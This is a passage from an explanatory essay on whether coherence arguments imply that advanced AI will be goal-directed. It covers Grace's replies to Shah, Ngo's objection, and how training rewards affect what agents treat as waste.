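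Nobody trades with the robot, so the theorem doesn't depend on money pumps happening in practice. Wentworth and Lorell also show how to extend the theorem to agents whose choices are only approximately optimal. But the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as most real agents are. Such an agent might leave itself a note and come back to read it, so the value of an earlier state would depend on what the agent could learn from that state.

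### Coherence as a pressure

Grace makes two replies to Shah in the same article that describes the trip to Paris. The first is that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. The second relies on her point that coherence depends on an agent's inner preferences as well as its behaviour.

She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second wants to go out, but one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

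In her machine example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a version with morning classes for $7 a week, and later saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership without mornings, although the ordinary one cost $5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, it has a reason to change by its own standards.

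Grace thinks that changes of this kind will usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on valuing a red ball at twelve blue balls than to develop a desire for the exact sequence of trades it has already made. An agent that values things consistently also wastes less, because it no longer undoes its own work. If this is right, Shah's twitching robot is possible but unlikely to result from making an inconsistent agent more coherent.

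The pressure could also come from an agent's makers, or from competition with more coherent agents. An agent that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, but only ten on other days, is consistent if it cares what day it is. But suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your assistant then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Grace points out that the two of you together could have done better. The purchase is a loss on your list of outcomes, where a red ball is the same on any day, so you have a reason to change the assistant even if it has no reason to change itself.

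AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to become more coherent without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The risk of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can change its own preferences.

These conditions may often fail. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

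In a comment on the article, Ngo objected that we don't know what it means for a real agent to have preferences apart from its behaviour. He compared expected utility to the "health points" in computer games. A character with no points left dies, and we could prove that, within the game, having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, and a points system might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Ngo thinks we similarly learn little about how an agent's goals work by talking about utilities.

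The example of the couples in the cars makes it plausible that two agents can behave alike and still differ in what they want. We can ask the couples what they want, but to use Grace's argument to predict how a particular machine will change, we would need some similar way to find out what it is trying to do.

### What training rewards

Another reply to Shah is that the way developers train AI systems makes strange utility functions unlikely. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different strategies, and training strengthens those that lead to higher rewards. If the rewards depend on results, a strategy that goes in circles will usually do badly, so training will tend to remove it. Developers already train language models partly by rewarding them for solving problems correctly.

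This is a good reason to expect that trained agents won't waste whatever their training rewards. It also provides the premise Shah said was missing, since this kind of training favours systems that bring about particular results. Shah wrote that the growing promise of deep reinforcement learning had made him think powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, although he didn't think this was clear.

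The developer's choice of rewards determines what counts as waste. If a delivery robot gets a reward for each parcel it delivers and a penalty for using its battery, it should learn not to drive in circles. A robot rewarded for each mile may do best by driving in circles. Both robots could be perfectly coherent, so we can't predict which will drive in circles without knowing what their training rewarded.

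The same issue affects any test of a language model's preferences. A researcher can list several outcomes, ask the model to choose between each pair, and count how often its choices form a circle, but the result depends on how the researcher defines the outcomes. Suppose the model always picks the option mentioned first. It contradicts itself when the order is reversed if order is irrelevant, but its choices follow a simple rule if being mentioned first counts as part of the option. Most researchers would reasonably treat order as irrelevant, because they want to know what the model would choose between the outcomes themselves. Their test then measures how consistent the model is about the outcomes on their list.

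Some people also doubt that training for ability will make a model coherent in general. People who want to get things done study, earn money and make useful friends. Resolving their inner conflicts might instead take a long holiday to think, which can get in the way of achieving anything else. One response is that an agent needs to be coherent within a task, but not necessarily across tasks. An agent can't finish a long project if it keeps changing its mind about what the project is for, so training on longer projects should make agents more consistent within each one. But a model could work steadily towards one user's goal for a week and towards an opposing goal for another user the next week. Its choices would conflict if we left the users' instructions out of the outcomes, but would be consistent if it cared about doing as each user asked.
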